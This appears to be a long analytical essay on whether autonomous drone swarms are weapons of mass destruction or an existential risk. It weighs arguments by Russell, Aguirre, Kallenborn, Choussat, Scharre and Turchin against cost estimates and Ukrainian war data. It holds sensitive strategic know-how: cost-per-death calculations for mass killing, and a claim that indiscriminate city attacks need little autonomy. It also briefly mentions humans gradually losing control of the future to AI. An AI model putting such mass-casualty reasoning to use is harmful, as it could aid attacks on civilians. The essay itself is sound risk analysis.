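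### Critical systems and how failure spreads

*Classifying global catastrophic risks* (Avin, Wintle and colleagues, 2018) instead classifies risks by which critical system fails, how the failure spreads around the world, and why people do not prevent or limit it. A critical system is one whose disruption beyond some limit could significantly reduce humanity's ability to survive in its current form. Critical systems include the body's cells and organs, ecosystems, physical systems such as the climate, and social and technological systems such as food supply and health care.

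In a pandemic, the human body is the first system to fail. The virus copies itself and spreads through air travel, a network that people built. Prevention can fail in several ways even if the virus is the same. A government might spend too little on monitoring animal diseases, or a laboratory with too few staff or weak supervision might let the virus escape, which better animal monitoring would do little to prevent.

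Separating the original failure from its spread makes it easier to notice when a claim doesn't explain how local damage would become global. A crop failure can be a disaster in one region and still fall far short of a global catastrophe, unless something carries the damage further. The separation also shows that very different events can cause harm in the same way. An asteroid impact, a huge volcanic eruption and a nuclear war could all block sunlight and cause famine, so ways of producing food without sunlight would help after any of them.

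Avin and colleagues list weaponised AI among eight hypothetical scenarios, alongside nuclear war and pandemics, but they describe weaponising advanced AI as more speculative than nuclear winter or an engineered pandemic. Its inclusion means that they thought the scenario plausible enough to classify, but it gives campaigners no evidence that the scenario would work.

Neither framework covers every existential catastrophe. Avin and colleagues consider the loss of a large part of the population but say little about why the rest might die. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues discuss that but set aside disasters that ruin humanity's future without killing everyone. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) treats a permanent loss of human influence over the future as a separate outcome, which need not begin with a disaster. People might gradually hand over decisions until they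 had no realistic way to take them back. Anyone who predicts such a loss would have to explain why it would be permanent, and a failure to recover by a particular date would not be enough.

### Six questions for an advocate

Together, these frameworks suggest six questions for anyone who says that a weapon threatens human existence:

1. Who starts it, and why?
2. How many people does it harm at first?
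3. What carries the harm to people whom nobody attacked?
4. Why do defence and adaptation fail?
5. Why do the survivors not recover?
6. Which measurements could show that the account is wrong?

Weapons differ from diseases most in that a bullet's harm doesn't spread from its victims to other people, as a virus does. Someone who claims that autonomous weapons threaten human existence, but can't explain how the harm would spread, can still argue that an attacker would deliberately target people nearly everywhere. That argument is coherent, but it requires a great deal of evidence about the attacker's motives, the number of weapons and their reach.

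Defence includes what people do once they notice the danger, as well as the protection they already have. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues note that a response can be weakened when the harm is hard to recognise, moves too fast, or destroys the trust and communication that cooperation depends on. They also warn against plans that the disaster would disable, such as instructions for a power cut that exist only on a computer. A slow and obvious attack gives people time to hide, jam the weapons, shoot back or negotiate, so anyone who claims that such an attack could threaten human existence has more to explain.

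Nobody can run a trial of human extinction, but researchers can measure individual links in an account of how it might happen, such as contagion, production rates or the height of smoke. In a pandemic, for example, if each infected person infects fewer than one other on average, the outbreak dies out and the account fails. Sienicki and Sienicki want researchers to say which observations would strengthen or weaken each link. They also distinguish observed mechanisms from plausible extrapolations, and both from existential outcomes. Evidence for one link does not automatically support the next.

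Someone who calls autonomous weapons only a risk factor for nuclear war can borrow the existing answers for nuclear war, including the weak ones.

Nuclear war itself has good answers to some of the questions and poor answers to others.

| Question | Answer for nuclear war | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Who starts it, and why? | A nuclear-armed government, through escalation or a false alarm | Strong on possibility, weak on probability |
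| How many does it harm at first? | Tens to hundreds of millions in the wars that researchers have modelled | Strong, if the assumed targets are right |
| What carries the harm further? | Soot blocks sunlight and harvests fail | Strong once soot is high up, disputed before that |
| Why do defence and adaptation fail? | Trade stops, and people cannot produce enough other food in time | Uncertain, because it depends on behaviour |
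| Why do survivors not recover? | Further disasters, or a permanent loss of industry | Weak |
| What could show it wrong? | Fuel in cities, soot from fires, height of smoke, crop yields | Strong in principle, though key data are missing |

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues classify two versions of extinction through nuclear war. In one, a false alarm starts the war and a nuclear winter makes the planet unable to support people. In the other, a conventional war turns nuclear and some people survive but never rebuild, and they later die in a disaster that an advanced society could easily have avoided. Evidence that a nuclear winter would be mild counts heavily against the first version and much less against the second.

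### Chains of steps and separate routes

The risk from a chain of necessary steps is the product of their probabilities. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues write the risk of extinction as *p* = *c* × *g* × *e*, where *c* is the chance that a threat causes a catastrophe, *g* is the chance that this catastrophe becomes global, and *e* is the chance that the global catastrophe causes extinction. If, to use invented figures, these chances were 10%, 20% and 5% for an engineered virus, the chance of extinction would be 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.05, or 1 in 1,000.

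A chain of events can be unlikely even if each step is likely. Four steps with an 80% chance each have only a 41% chance of all happening. A chain is never more likely than its least likely step, so one very unlikely step makes the whole chain unlikely. Alexey Turchin's conditions for catastrophic drone swarms, as Maas and colleagues report them, form such a chain. Among other things, drones would have to become extremely cheap and defences would have to lag.

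Separate routes to the same outcome make it more likely. If there are three independent routes with a 10% chance each, the chance that at least one happens is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. Refuting one of them would still leave 19%. But if all three depended on the same event and always happened together, the total would be only 10%. Sienicki and Sienicki warn against assuming independence for this reason, and the four proposed routes from autonomous weapons to catastrophe share some conditions, such as cheap mass production. Adding routes also raises the total very little if each is very unlikely. Four routes with a 0.1% chance each cannot add up to more than 0.4%.

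Multiplying the probabilities of successive steps can also make a risk look much too small. In 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination and gave each a 50% chance, or less than 2% overall, but Trump won. After Trump had passed four stages, Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, while prediction markets put his chance of winning at 74%. Passing the early stages was evidence that Trump was a stronger candidate than Silver had thought, so the estimated chances of passing the later stages should have been higher.

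Each probability in a chain of events leading to disaster has to take the earlier steps as given. A virus that has already spread around the world is probably unusually contagious, so it is more likely than an average virus to defeat the remaining defences. One disaster can also weaken the defences against another. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues give the example of the deadliest accident in aviation, a collision between two planes on a runway in Tenerife. A terrorist attack at another airport had diverted planes there, and the congestion prevented them from using separate routes for taxiing and take-off. People are also reluctant to call any step 99% certain, so a sceptic can make almost any danger look small by dividing it into enough steps.

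### Vivid mechanisms and unknown ones

Asking for a mechanism has a drawback, because people tend to find a detailed story more convincing than a vague one, even when the detailed story must be less likely. In 1982 the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman asked 245 students about events in the following year. Some put the chance of a flood somewhere in North America that drowned more than 1,000 people at 2.2% on average. Others put the chance of a California earthquake causing such a flood at 3.1%. The second estimate should have been lower, because the first also covered floods caused by earthquakes in California.

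Experts made the same mistake. At a forecasting conference in Istanbul, Tversky and Kahneman asked 115 participants, mostly professional analysts, about the probability of a complete break in diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union. Those asked about the break alone put it at 0.14% on average. Those asked about a Russian invasion of Poland together with the break put the combination at 0.47%, more than three times as high. The invasion gave the break a plausible cause, which made it easier to imagine.

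A detailed account of nuclear winter may therefore make nuclear war seem more likely to end humanity than it is, and a film about tiny killer drones could do the same for autonomous weapons. Tversky and Kahneman argued that judging risks by scenarios also makes an outcome with one sequence of plausible steps seem more likely than an equally probable outcome that could happen in many unlikely ways. The danger from a new technology may be of the second kind, in which case people would underestimate it.

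The history of nuclear weapons is a good reason not to dismiss a danger just because nobody can explain it yet. Nuclear weapons had existed for 37 years before Crutzen and Birks drew attention to the smoke from the fires a nuclear war would start. Someone who asked in 1981 how the harm from such a war would spread would have heard mainly about fallout, dust and ozone damage, and might have concluded that distant countries were fairly safe. In *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*, Turchin and Denkenberger describe several dozen ways AI could cause a global catastrophe, and they think their list probably omits some of the most serious.

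Still, a search that finds no route to catastrophe is some evidence that none exists. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a technology has a hidden route to catastrophe, and a 50% chance that researchers would have found it by now if one existed. If they have found none, the chance that one exists falls to about 5%. It would fall further after a more thorough search, and hardly at all if nobody had looked properly. For autonomous weapons, an undiscovered physical effect like nuclear winter seems unlikely, because they kill with bullets and explosives whose effects are well known. A surprise in how governments and societies react to them seems much more likely.

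How much an advocate has to prove should depend on what the advocate wants. Research into a possible danger, or some caution while a weapon is still rare, can be worthwhile even if nobody can yet explain every step that would lead to catastrophe. But any powerful new technology might cause harm in ways nobody has identified, so that possibility can't justify singling out autonomous weapons as a threat comparable to nuclear war. To support that comparison, an advocate needs specific answers to the six questions, at least about as good as the imperfect ones for nuclear war.

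## The case that drone swarms are weapons of mass destruction

People who argue that drone swarms are weapons of mass destruction have focused mostly on how many people an attack would harm at first, which is one of the six questions. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, has argued since 2015 that autonomous weapons will become weapons of mass destruction. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist at the Future of Life Institute, and the security analysts Zachary Kallenborn and Felix Choussat have made similar arguments. They disagree about some important details, but they all think that software will mean killing is no longer limited by the number of people willing and able to do it.

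### Killing without soldiers

Remote-controlled drones keep soldiers out of danger, but each one needs a pilot, much as each rifle needs a soldier. With weapons that choose their own targets, Russell said in an interview with Crowder (2017), "you can have as much death as you want." He compared autonomous weapons to Google, which serves a billion customers without a billion employees. Google's software repeats the same steps for every customer, and the company buys more computers when it needs them.

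Autonomy therefore matters much more for large attacks than for small ones. Russell told Crowder that someone with a few dozen drones might as well use human pilots, who were still better at the job. Pilots become impractical for tens of thousands of drones. Kallenborn (2020) points out in *Are Drone Swarms Weapons of Mass Destruction?* that the US Air Force already had trouble staffing its drone units, and that about a third of the operators in one focus group showed signs of burnout.

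An attacker with that many drones can also tolerate many failures. A self-driving car has to be almost perfectly reliable, but Russell thinks a weapon that worked half the time would be good enough.

In *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, Russell calls drone swarms "cheap, selective, scalable weapons of mass destruction" and imagines someone killing a million people by typing a command. By "selective" he means that a swarm could pick out all the men of fighting age in a city, or everyone in one ethnic or religious group, and leave the buildings standing. By "scalable" he means that a conflict could grow from ten deaths to 100,000 without crossing an obvious line. The first use of a nuclear weapon in a war would cross such a line.

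These features could make an attack more likely as well as more deadly. In *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care*, Aguirre suggests that people who would hesitate to kill everyone in a city might hesitate less if they could choose the victims, and that a conqueror would rather take the city intact. He accepts that the same precision could also protect civilians, if the attacker wanted it to.

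Autonomy removes one limit on how many people an attacker can kill, but money, factories, transport and the target's defences are limits too. Russell, Aguirre and two colleagues therefore go too far when they describe mass killing by a few people as "an inescapable logical consequence of autonomy" in their reply to a critic, which *The Perils Of Loitering Ord(i)nances* (2018) reproduces at length.

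### What each death would cost

The Future of Life Institute's estimate of 400 dollars per death, which appeared in Aguirre's 2020 essay, comes from a short formula:

cost per death = (price of one drone × 2) ÷ share of drones that kill someone

The 2 accounts for the cost of delivery. All three inputs are guesses, and the price is for a mass-produced weapon that did not exist when Aguirre wrote.

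More recent prices are higher. According to Choussat (2026), small attack drones cost about 500 dollars, and a module that lets a drone finish its attack without a radio link adds about 500 dollars. Three-quarters of some types of drone never reach their targets. The table combines these figures and also includes a case in which only one drone in twenty kills someone. The calculation is crude, because a drone that reaches its target doesn't always kill, and because soldiers at the front have far better defences than people in most cities.

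| Assumptions | Price of a drone | Share that kill | Cost per death | Cost of 100,000 deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aguirre's estimate | $100 | 50% | $400 | $40 million |
| Aguirre's price, many failures | $100 | 5% | $4,000 | $400 million |
| Choussat's figures for 2026 | $1,000 | 25% | $8,000 | $800 million |
| 2026 price, many failures | $1,000 | 5% | $40,000 | $4 billion |

The highest cost is a hundred times the lowest. Many governments could pay any of these sums, but very few terrorist groups could pay even $400 million. Russell and his colleagues mention one exception, Islamic State, which had an estimated budget of $2 billion in 2015, when it ruled a large territory.

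Aguirre compares the drones with nuclear weapons, which he says cost billions of dollars to develop and tens to hundreds of millions per warhead. If a warhead costs 100 million dollars and kills 200,000 people, the number he cites for a strike on downtown San Francisco, each death costs 500 dollars, not counting the missile. So even on Aguirre's figures drones are only slightly cheaper per death than a nuclear bomb, and on the 2026 figures they cost 16 times as much.

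The main advantage of drones is that a buyer with a small budget can get a few of them, whereas a government that wants one nuclear bomb must first pay for an entire nuclear programme. Aguirre also expects drones to become cheaper and more effective as technology improves, which he thinks is much less true of nuclear weapons.

Somebody would still have to develop the weapon. Russell guessed in 2017 that a wartime crash programme could produce high-quality miniature drones in less than two years, and Aguirre thought a fairly small programme at a major military could do it within a few years. No public evidence shows that any government has tried, so neither forecast has had a real test.

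### Kallenborn's classification

Kallenborn's 2020 study, written for a US Air Force research centre, examines whether drone swarms belong in the same category as nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Existing definitions of weapons of mass destruction are not much help, and one scholar counted 20 within the US government alone. Some only list the weapons that qualify, so they can't be used to judge a new one. Others go by the number of deaths, and would include the airliners that terrorists hijacked on 11 September 2001. The UN definition covers future weapons with effects comparable to those of existing weapons of mass destruction. But these include the toxin ricin, which assassins have used to kill single victims, so the definition would also cover a handgun.

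Kallenborn gives three reasons why governments treat weapons of mass destruction differently from other weapons. They can do far more harm, they can't spare civilians, and they harm people in unusual ways, such as through disease or radiation, that call for special defences.

Kallenborn defines a swarm as a group of drones that communicate and adjust to one another. He thinks most swarms do not qualify as weapons of mass destruction, because people can still control what the drones attack. He makes an exception for swarms that are armed and fully autonomous, meaning that they move and choose targets by themselves.

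He argues that such a swarm could do enough harm because its owner can keep adding drones until it passes any threshold for mass killing. It would also be bad at sparing civilians, because its software would have to tell a rifle from a rake, perhaps in rain or shadow, and then work out whether the person with the rifle was a soldier, a farmer or a wounded soldier whom the law protects. Mobility makes mistakes more dangerous. A gun turret on the Antarctic ice that picks its own targets threatens almost nobody, but the same turret on wheels could reach a research station. *In Defense of 'WMD'* (Kallenborn, 2020) adds that if one drone mistakes civilian vehicles for military transports, it may pass the mistake on to all the others.

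Drone swarms use ordinary bullets and explosives, so they do not harm people in an unusual way. Kallenborn thinks the other two reasons are enough. *AI Challenges for Society and Ethics* (2022) calls this a "strong case".

Both reasons are weaker than they look because they also apply to conventional weapons. Enough artillery shells would pass any threshold for mass killing, and ordinary bombs devastated Dresden and Tokyo, yet few people call artillery or bombers weapons of mass destruction. To explain why swarms are different, Kallenborn needs Aguirre's point that a few people could launch a very large number of drones.

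Kallenborn's argument about civilians conflicts with Russell's, because Kallenborn objects that swarms would be indiscriminate, while Russell fears that they would be selective. Russell considers the campaigners' focus on accidental killing a strategic mistake. Both could be right for a while, because software might sort people by visible features such as age or skin colour long before it could reliably recognise a civilian. Kallenborn also warns that swarms could appeal to governments planning genocide. But machine vision has improved a great deal since 2020, and further improvement will weaken Kallenborn's reason for the classification and strengthen Russell's.

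Kallenborn thinks that swarms could cause as many deaths as the bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but that they are unlikely to match most major nuclear weapons and that most swarms would do far less harm. In *Meet the future weapon of mass destruction, the drone swarm* (2021), he estimates that matching the harm at Nagasaki would take 39,000 armed drones, using the lowest estimate of deaths there and assuming that every drone kills one person. If half the drones failed, as Aguirre assumes, the attacker would need 78,000. The record at the time was 3,051 drones in the air at once, flying pre-programmed routes in a Chinese display.

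He also doubts that swarms would deter an enemy as nuclear weapons do. A threat deters only if the enemy expects the weapon to get through, and there are many more defences against drones than against a nuclear explosion. One research centre counted 537 counter-drone systems on the market.

Much of the case for the label is about policy. Treaties forbid placing weapons of mass destruction in space or on the seabed but do not fully define the term, so the classification would extend those bans to some swarms. It could also affect decisions about going to war. In a 2012 poll, 17% of Americans favoured military involvement in Syria, but 63% said they would if the Syrian government used chemical weapons on its people.

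These may be good reasons to adopt the label, but it has always covered chemical weapons too. By Kallenborn's figures, chemical weapons killed about 90,000 people in the First World War, and hardly anyone thinks they threaten human existence.

### Why attacking civilians needs less autonomy

People still pilot most of the small attack drones in Ukraine, but Choussat, who works at the Center for AI Safety, argued in July 2026 that this is not evidence that autonomous mass killing is a long way off. A drone on a battlefield has to distinguish enemies from friends, see through camouflage and decoys, and find the weak points of armoured vehicles, all of which software still does badly. An attacker who wants to kill civilians at random needs software to do very little of this. Choussat quotes Azov, a Ukrainian brigade, as saying that such an attacker "can simply hit any target that moves."

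Kallenborn treats the weapon's poor ability to tell soldiers from civilians as a moral defect. Choussat argues that it also makes the weapon easy to build, and this argument is the most important addition to the case since 2020. Drones that can search inside buildings for people have existed since at least 2022, but they typically cost tens of thousands of dollars. Choussat expects drones for indiscriminate attacks to cost a few thousand dollars at most within years, if they don't already.

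He also describes how the deaths might continue after the first attack. Drones that found no victims immediately would stay in the city and wait. People could not safely go out for food or medical help, and rescuers could not get in. Choussat thinks the weeks after the attack would be much worse than the attack, and compares them to life on the Ukrainian front line, where soldiers hide in isolated foxholes because anyone who moves may be killed.

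Such a siege would harm people whom no drone had hit, which an ordinary shooting attack does not do on a large scale. But it would affect only one city, and nobody has ever carried one out. Choussat does not estimate how many people would die. Kallenborn found that how long a swarm could remain dangerous would vary greatly with its power supply and the weather. The comparison with the front line is also imperfect, because both armies there keep sending new drones. An attacker who could not do that would have fewer drones in the city each time one attacked, broke down or ran out of power.

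Choussat thinks such weapons would appeal most to weak states. The United States and China would probably be able to build them first, but they already have nuclear weapons and would gain little. A weaker state could use a swarm to threaten a powerful enemy's cities. Chemical weapons are hard to spread over an entire city, and a biological weapon could infect the people who released it. A swarm, by contrast, could besiege a city "while remaining contained within it". Kallenborn had thought swarms a poor deterrent because many defences against them are available, but Choussat doubts that those defences could cover whole cities.

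Readers raised several objections when the article appeared on the forum LessWrong as *Drone WMDs Don't Need Any New Technology*. Some pointed out that terrorists already have much simpler ways to kill civilians and seldom kill many. Others argued that a project of this size would need skilled engineers, a lot of money and repeated testing, which would give intelligence services time to notice it.

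Choussat answered that simpler attacks can't threaten a large part of a city, so they wouldn't give a state the deterrent it wants. He agreed that terrorists would not be the first to get swarms, but he expects them to get drones later, once several militaries have driven down the price, much as the Houthis in Yemen got Iranian Shahed drones. That seems plausible for small numbers, but it is less clear that a government would give tens of thousands of drones to a group it did not fully control, since the victims might retaliate against the supplier.

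### The Slaughterbots exchange

Many of these arguments first reached a wide audience through *Slaughterbots*, a short film that Russell made with funding from the Future of Life Institute. He showed it at a UN meeting in Geneva in November 2017. In the film, the head of an arms company demonstrates a palm-sized drone that recognises a face and kills its target. Unknown attackers then use such drones against university students and members of the US Congress.

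In an article for the Modern War Institute, Kallenborn recalls the fictional company's claim that 25 million dollars' worth of drones could wipe out half a city. At Aguirre's estimate of 400 dollars per death, those drones would kill 62,500 people, so the claim fits his estimate only for a fairly small city of about 125,000.

Paul Scharre, who had led the working group behind the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, criticised the film a month later in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum. In the opening, which appears in CNAS's *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017), he describes it as effective propaganda and "very much science fiction". Scharre did not dispute that the technology was feasible. Mind Matters' *Slaughterbots* (2018) quotes his list of four assumptions behind the plot, which he thought ranged from "questionable, at best, to completely fanciful":

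1. Governments will mass-produce tiny lethal drones as weapons of mass destruction.
2. No effective defence exists.
3. Governments cannot keep military-grade weapons away from terrorists.
4. Terrorists can carry out large, coordinated attacks.

Russell, Aguirre, Ariel Conn and Max Tegmark replied in the same magazine. On mass production, they pointed out that the Switchblade, a small American attack drone, was already in production and would be easy to use against civilians. Armies have since bought small attack drones in huge numbers, and Choussat attributes 80% of the casualties in Ukraine to drones. But armies want them for fighting other armies, and Choussat himself says that most countries have no motive to build indiscriminate swarms. Scharre has been right so far about what governments want, although drone factories could switch to making worse weapons more easily than in 2017.

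The two sides disagreed most sharply about defences. Scharre called the film's picture of helplessness a "farce" and said chicken wire could stop drones that small. Russell and his colleagues replied by citing the Blitz, the German bombing of British cities in 1940 and 1941. They wrote that after 40,000 bomber sorties, British countermeasures were no more than 1.5% effective, although Britain had every reason to improve them.

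The war in Ukraine supports Scharre's claim that defences exist, since so many drones fail to reach their targets. It also shows how quickly defences can become outdated. Radio jamming was the most important one, but it doesn't work against drones that trail a fibre-optic cable or steer themselves. Trench Art's *Every Drone Is Beatable* (2026) also argues that countermeasures can be beaten. The Blitz is a less frightening example than Russell and his colleagues suggest, since people who can't shoot down an attacker can still take shelter. It killed roughly 40,000 civilians, or about one per sortie, and Britain kept fighting.

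Later events have weakened Scharre's doubts about weapons spreading to terrorists more than his other doubts. The Cipher Brief's *The Cat and Mouse Game of Preventing Drone Nightmares* gives an estimate of 65 armed groups outside government control with sophisticated drone weapons. It also reports that 113 countries have military drones, up from 58 a decade earlier. But Scharre had conceded that nobody could stop terrorists from turning hobby drones into crude autonomous weapons. His doubts were about better weapons in large numbers, and the estimate doesn't show how many drones each group has or whether any of those drones choose their own targets.

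In his rejoinder *Debating Slaughterbots and the Future of Autonomous Weapons*, Scharre (2018) predicted that armed groups would launch more and larger drone attacks, with greater autonomy and eventually with swarms, but he did not expect the attacks to become large enough to count as mass destruction. His examples included an attack on a Russian air base in Syria with 13 homemade drones. Kallenborn's figure for Nagasaki is 3,000 times that number of drones. Armed groups have improved since then, but they would have to improve enormously to close that gap.

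Scharre's last two assumptions matter only if the attackers are terrorists. The film's plot depends on them, but the case in Choussat's article does not, because a government that builds its own swarm already has factories, engineers and an army. To answer the 2026 version of the argument, a critic has to explain why no government would want such a weapon, or why it would fail against a city.

### From one city to the world

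The case is fairly convincing for an attack on a single city. Within several years, a determined government could probably build enough autonomous drones to kill tens of thousands of people in a city with few defences, using far fewer soldiers than any earlier army would have needed. The number of deaths is uncertain because nobody has launched such an attack, but the argument does not depend on a scientific breakthrough.

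Supporters of this view rarely claim that swarms could cause human extinction. Kallenborn puts the upper limit of the harm near that of Hiroshima, and Choussat thinks states would want swarms partly because the harm would stay in one place. Russell's million deaths would meet Maas and colleagues' threshold for a global catastrophe only if they were spread over several regions. Aguirre goes further and suggests that autonomous weapons could become as large a threat as nuclear weapons if they received even a fraction of the same resources. He does not explain how the killing would spread around the world, and much of his essay is about the separate danger that autonomous weapons could start a nuclear war.

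*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) includes drone swarms among the technologies that could increase the risk of catastrophes up to human extinction, on the grounds that a large aircraft hangar could hold one deadly insect-sized drone for every person on Earth. This calculation covers only storage space, and the drones would still have to find and kill eight billion people.

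## Could swarms kill on a global scale?

Hardly anyone has tried to work out what it would take for drone swarms to kill people worldwide. The one direct attempt is *Could slaughterbots wipe out humanity?* (2018) by Alexey Turchin, who studies catastrophic risks. He estimated how many drones an attacker would need, what they would cost and how they would reach their victims. He concluded that swarms alone could cause human extinction but are unlikely to. His numbers are easy to update, because armies have since made and used small attack drones by the million.

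### Turchin's model

Turchin started with a deliberately oversimplified case that ignored defences and the attacker's motives. He assumed that every drone would find and kill one person, destroying itself in the process, and rounded the world's population up to 10 billion. The cheapest small drones with a camera cost about 30 dollars in 2018, so 10 billion would cost 300 billion dollars, not counting delivery. Turchin thought this was more than any superpower would pay. He set the limit at 100 billion dollars, about the price of a new fleet of American nuclear submarines, which allows 10 dollars per drone.

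He expected prices to fall that far because a standard formula for economies of scale suggested that making a thousand times as many drones would cut the cost of each to about a seventh, or roughly $1.30. On that basis, he thought factories could make tens of billions of small military drones in the 2020s.

Delivery looked harder, because a small drone's battery lasted about ten minutes, enough for one or two kilometres. Better engines might extend the range to 1,000 kilometres, still too short to cross an ocean. Drones that recharged from sunlight might cover 10 kilometres a day and take years to cross a continent. An attacker could instead carry the drones close to their victims, but a billion drones at 100 grams each would weigh 100,000 tonnes.

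Turchin was pessimistic about defences. He thought a few thousand people in bunkers and submarines might be well protected, but only for months, while billions would have no protection because nobody can stay in a basement for more than a few days. Killing people on warships and military bases might take hundreds of drones per death, but so few people are there that this would add only about a billion drones to the total. He also listed submarines and remote islands as places where a few people might survive, so even in his model the drones might not kill everyone.

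Almost nobody has a reason to kill all of humanity, so Turchin looks for ways it could happen through an excess of weapons or by accident. He estimates that the nuclear arms race left the Soviet Union with about a hundred times the weapons it needed to do unacceptable damage to an undefended United States. A drone arms race might produce a similar excess, and a hacker or a mistaken command could then turn those drones on everyone. A war to unite the planet under one government might also give someone a reason to send robot forces everywhere.

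He then takes five common objections and turns each into a condition that would have to hold before swarms could become a global risk.

| Objection | Condition for a global risk |
|---|---|
| Drones are expensive | A basic drone costs less than $10, perhaps less than $1 |
| Superintelligent AI will arrive first | It arrives at least several years after software as good as a self-driving car's fits in a small drone |
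| Drones can't fly far | They can travel more than 1,000 km, perhaps with the help of carriers |
| Defence is easy | Swarms outnumber their targets and can get past defences |
| Nobody would build or use them this way | Cheap mass production, intense conflict and arms races, or cyberattacks and command errors |

Turchin puts the chance of extinction by this route at 1%, but gives no time period or calculation. If the five conditions were independent, each would need about a 40% chance to give 1%. That seems high for the condition that a killer drone costs less than a restaurant meal. The estimate is also ten times Toby Ord's figure for an existential catastrophe from nuclear war over the next century, and nearly twice what specialists gave for extinction through nuclear weapons. It is hard to see why swarms would be a greater risk than nuclear war, so the 1% is probably best read as roughly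 meaning "unlikely".

### The cost of a worldwide attack

Turchin's calculation becomes more realistic if some of the drones fail:

cost = number of people × price of one drone ÷ share of drones that kill someone

Aguirre estimates a cost of 400 dollars per death, including failures and delivery. At that rate, killing 8.2 billion people would cost about 3.3 trillion dollars. If a drone costs 500 dollars and one in ten kills someone, each death costs 5,000 dollars and the total is 41 trillion dollars, not counting delivery.

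The Stockholm research institute SIPRI puts the world's military spending in 2025 at 2.9 trillion dollars, the highest it has ever recorded and 2.5% of the world's economic output. The lower estimate is slightly more than that. The higher one is about 14 times as much, or more than a third of the world's annual output.

Smaller catastrophes would be much more affordable.

| Deaths | At $400 each | At $5,000 each |
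|---|---|---|
| 1 million | $400 million | $5 billion |
| 10 million | $4 billion | $50 billion |
| 820 million (a tenth of humanity) | $328 billion | $4.1 trillion |
| 8.2 billion | $3.3 trillion | $41 trillion |

Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, says his intelligence services obtained documents showing that Russia plans to spend 12 billion dollars next year on jet-powered drones and loitering munitions (Fratsyvir, 2026, *Russia plans to spend $12 billion on jet-powered drones, loitering munitions*). Even at the higher price, that sum would pay for more than the million deaths that Maas and colleagues set as the threshold for a global catastrophe. Cost therefore doesn't rule out a catastrophe on that scale, although the attacker would still have to reach several regions of the world and overcome their defences.

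The formula is least reliable for the largest attacks, because it uses the same cost for killing the last person as for the first. Survivors would hide and scatter, and drones would have to search the same land for fewer and fewer people. Halving the population 20 times would leave about 8,000 people. If each halving cost as much as the first, the total at the higher price would be 410 trillion dollars, or more than three years of the world's output. Nobody knows how quickly the cost per person would rise, but an estimate for one crowded city can't just be multiplied by the number of people on Earth.

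### Evidence from Ukraine

The war in Ukraine has produced much better evidence about small drones than Turchin had in 2018, including evidence of how many a country can make. The Australian Army Research Centre reports that seven Ukrainian companies made about 5,000 drones a year in 2022. By 2025, more than 500 companies were making 4.5 million first-person-view drones a year. *Pentagon Admits US Is Far Behind Ukraine in Drone Production* (Zakharchenko, 2026) reports that Ukraine expected to make 6 to 7 million of them in 2026, while the Pentagon planned to order fewer than 200,000 by the following February. *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year* (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026) reports that Zelensky put Ukraine's output of drones of all kinds at 10 million a year and its target at 20 million.

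If one drone in ten succeeded, killing everyone would take 82 billion drones, or 8,200 years of production at 10 million a year. At Aguirre's success rate of one in two, it would still take more than 1,600 years. If output doubled every year from 10 million, the total would reach 82 billion in about 13 years. But the drones made in the thirteenth year alone would cost about 20 trillion dollars at today's price, nearly a fifth of the world's annual economic output, so growth would almost certainly stop long before that.

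Output is rising fast. *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry* (Powers, 2026) reports that deliveries to the ministry's procurement agency were almost 3.7 times those in the same period of 2025. The headline somewhat overstates the increase, since deliveries to one agency are not the same as national production. The number of first-person-view drones grew much more slowly, from 4.5 million to 6 or 7 million.

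Drone prices have not fallen as Turchin forecast. Between 2022 and 2025, Ukrainian drone output grew about 900-fold, close to the thousandfold increase in his formula, but a small attack drone still costs about 500 dollars. The comparison is a little unfair because these drones are larger and carry more than those he had in mind, but the price is still at least 50 times what his model requires.

#### How many drones it takes

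Small drones cause most of the casualties in this war. The Ukrainian defence ministry attributes 302,000 Russian casualties, dead and wounded, to its drones between January and 25 October 2026. ArmyInform's *Russian Losses From Ukrainian Drone Strikes Exceed 300,000 personnel this year* (2026) gives totals of about 26,000 to 34,000 for each full month, with no clear upward trend. The ministry has an interest in reporting a high total, though it says it has video of every strike.

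The Public's *Ukrainian drones have changed the course of the war* cites Ukraine's commander-in-chief as saying that the country's drones flew more than 11,000 combat missions a day in March. That is about 340,000 missions over the month, compared with nearly 34,000 casualties, or roughly ten missions per casualty. If a third of the casualties died, which is only a guess, each death took 30 missions. At that rate, killing 8.2 billion people would cost 123 trillion dollars, assuming that every mission used up one 500-dollar drone.

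This rate probably understates how deadly drones are, because many missions target guns, vehicles and buildings. The same commander reported more than 150,000 targets struck in March, over four times the number of casualties. But the rate counts only missions, so it leaves out drones that break, get lost or never leave the warehouse. Osborne's *Ukraine Uses 80% Drones For Russian Target Strikes* reports more than 800,000 targets struck in 2025, or roughly one for every five or six first-person-view drones made that year.

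#### How defences adapt

Jamming stops fewer drones than it used to because more of them trail a fibre-optic cable. Vivdych (2026), in *20% to 70%: Ukraine's National Guard rewired its drone war around cables*, reports that 70% of the drones the National Guard uses now have such a cable, up from about 20%.

Defences against larger, long-range drones are often much better. A study by RUSI, a British defence institute, found that only about 10% of Ukrainian strike drones get past Russian air defences to their targets. Militarnyi's *Around 10% of Strike Drones Reach Targets After Penetrating Russian Air Defenses* reports that Ukraine often has to send more than 100 drones at a well-defended target just to exhaust the defences. The researchers also found that defences can improve a great deal. Nearly 70% of one type of guided rocket hit their targets in 2022, but by 2025 often only about 8% did.

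Attackers adapt too. *A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026) compares how many long-range drones Russia launched each week with how many Ukraine shot down. Russia launched 2,500 in one week in May, but Ukraine had greatly increased its supply of interceptor drones. Russian launches then fell. Russia responded with more faster, jet-powered drones, launching about 350 in June and 1,500 in July, and the share that Ukraine intercepted dropped again.

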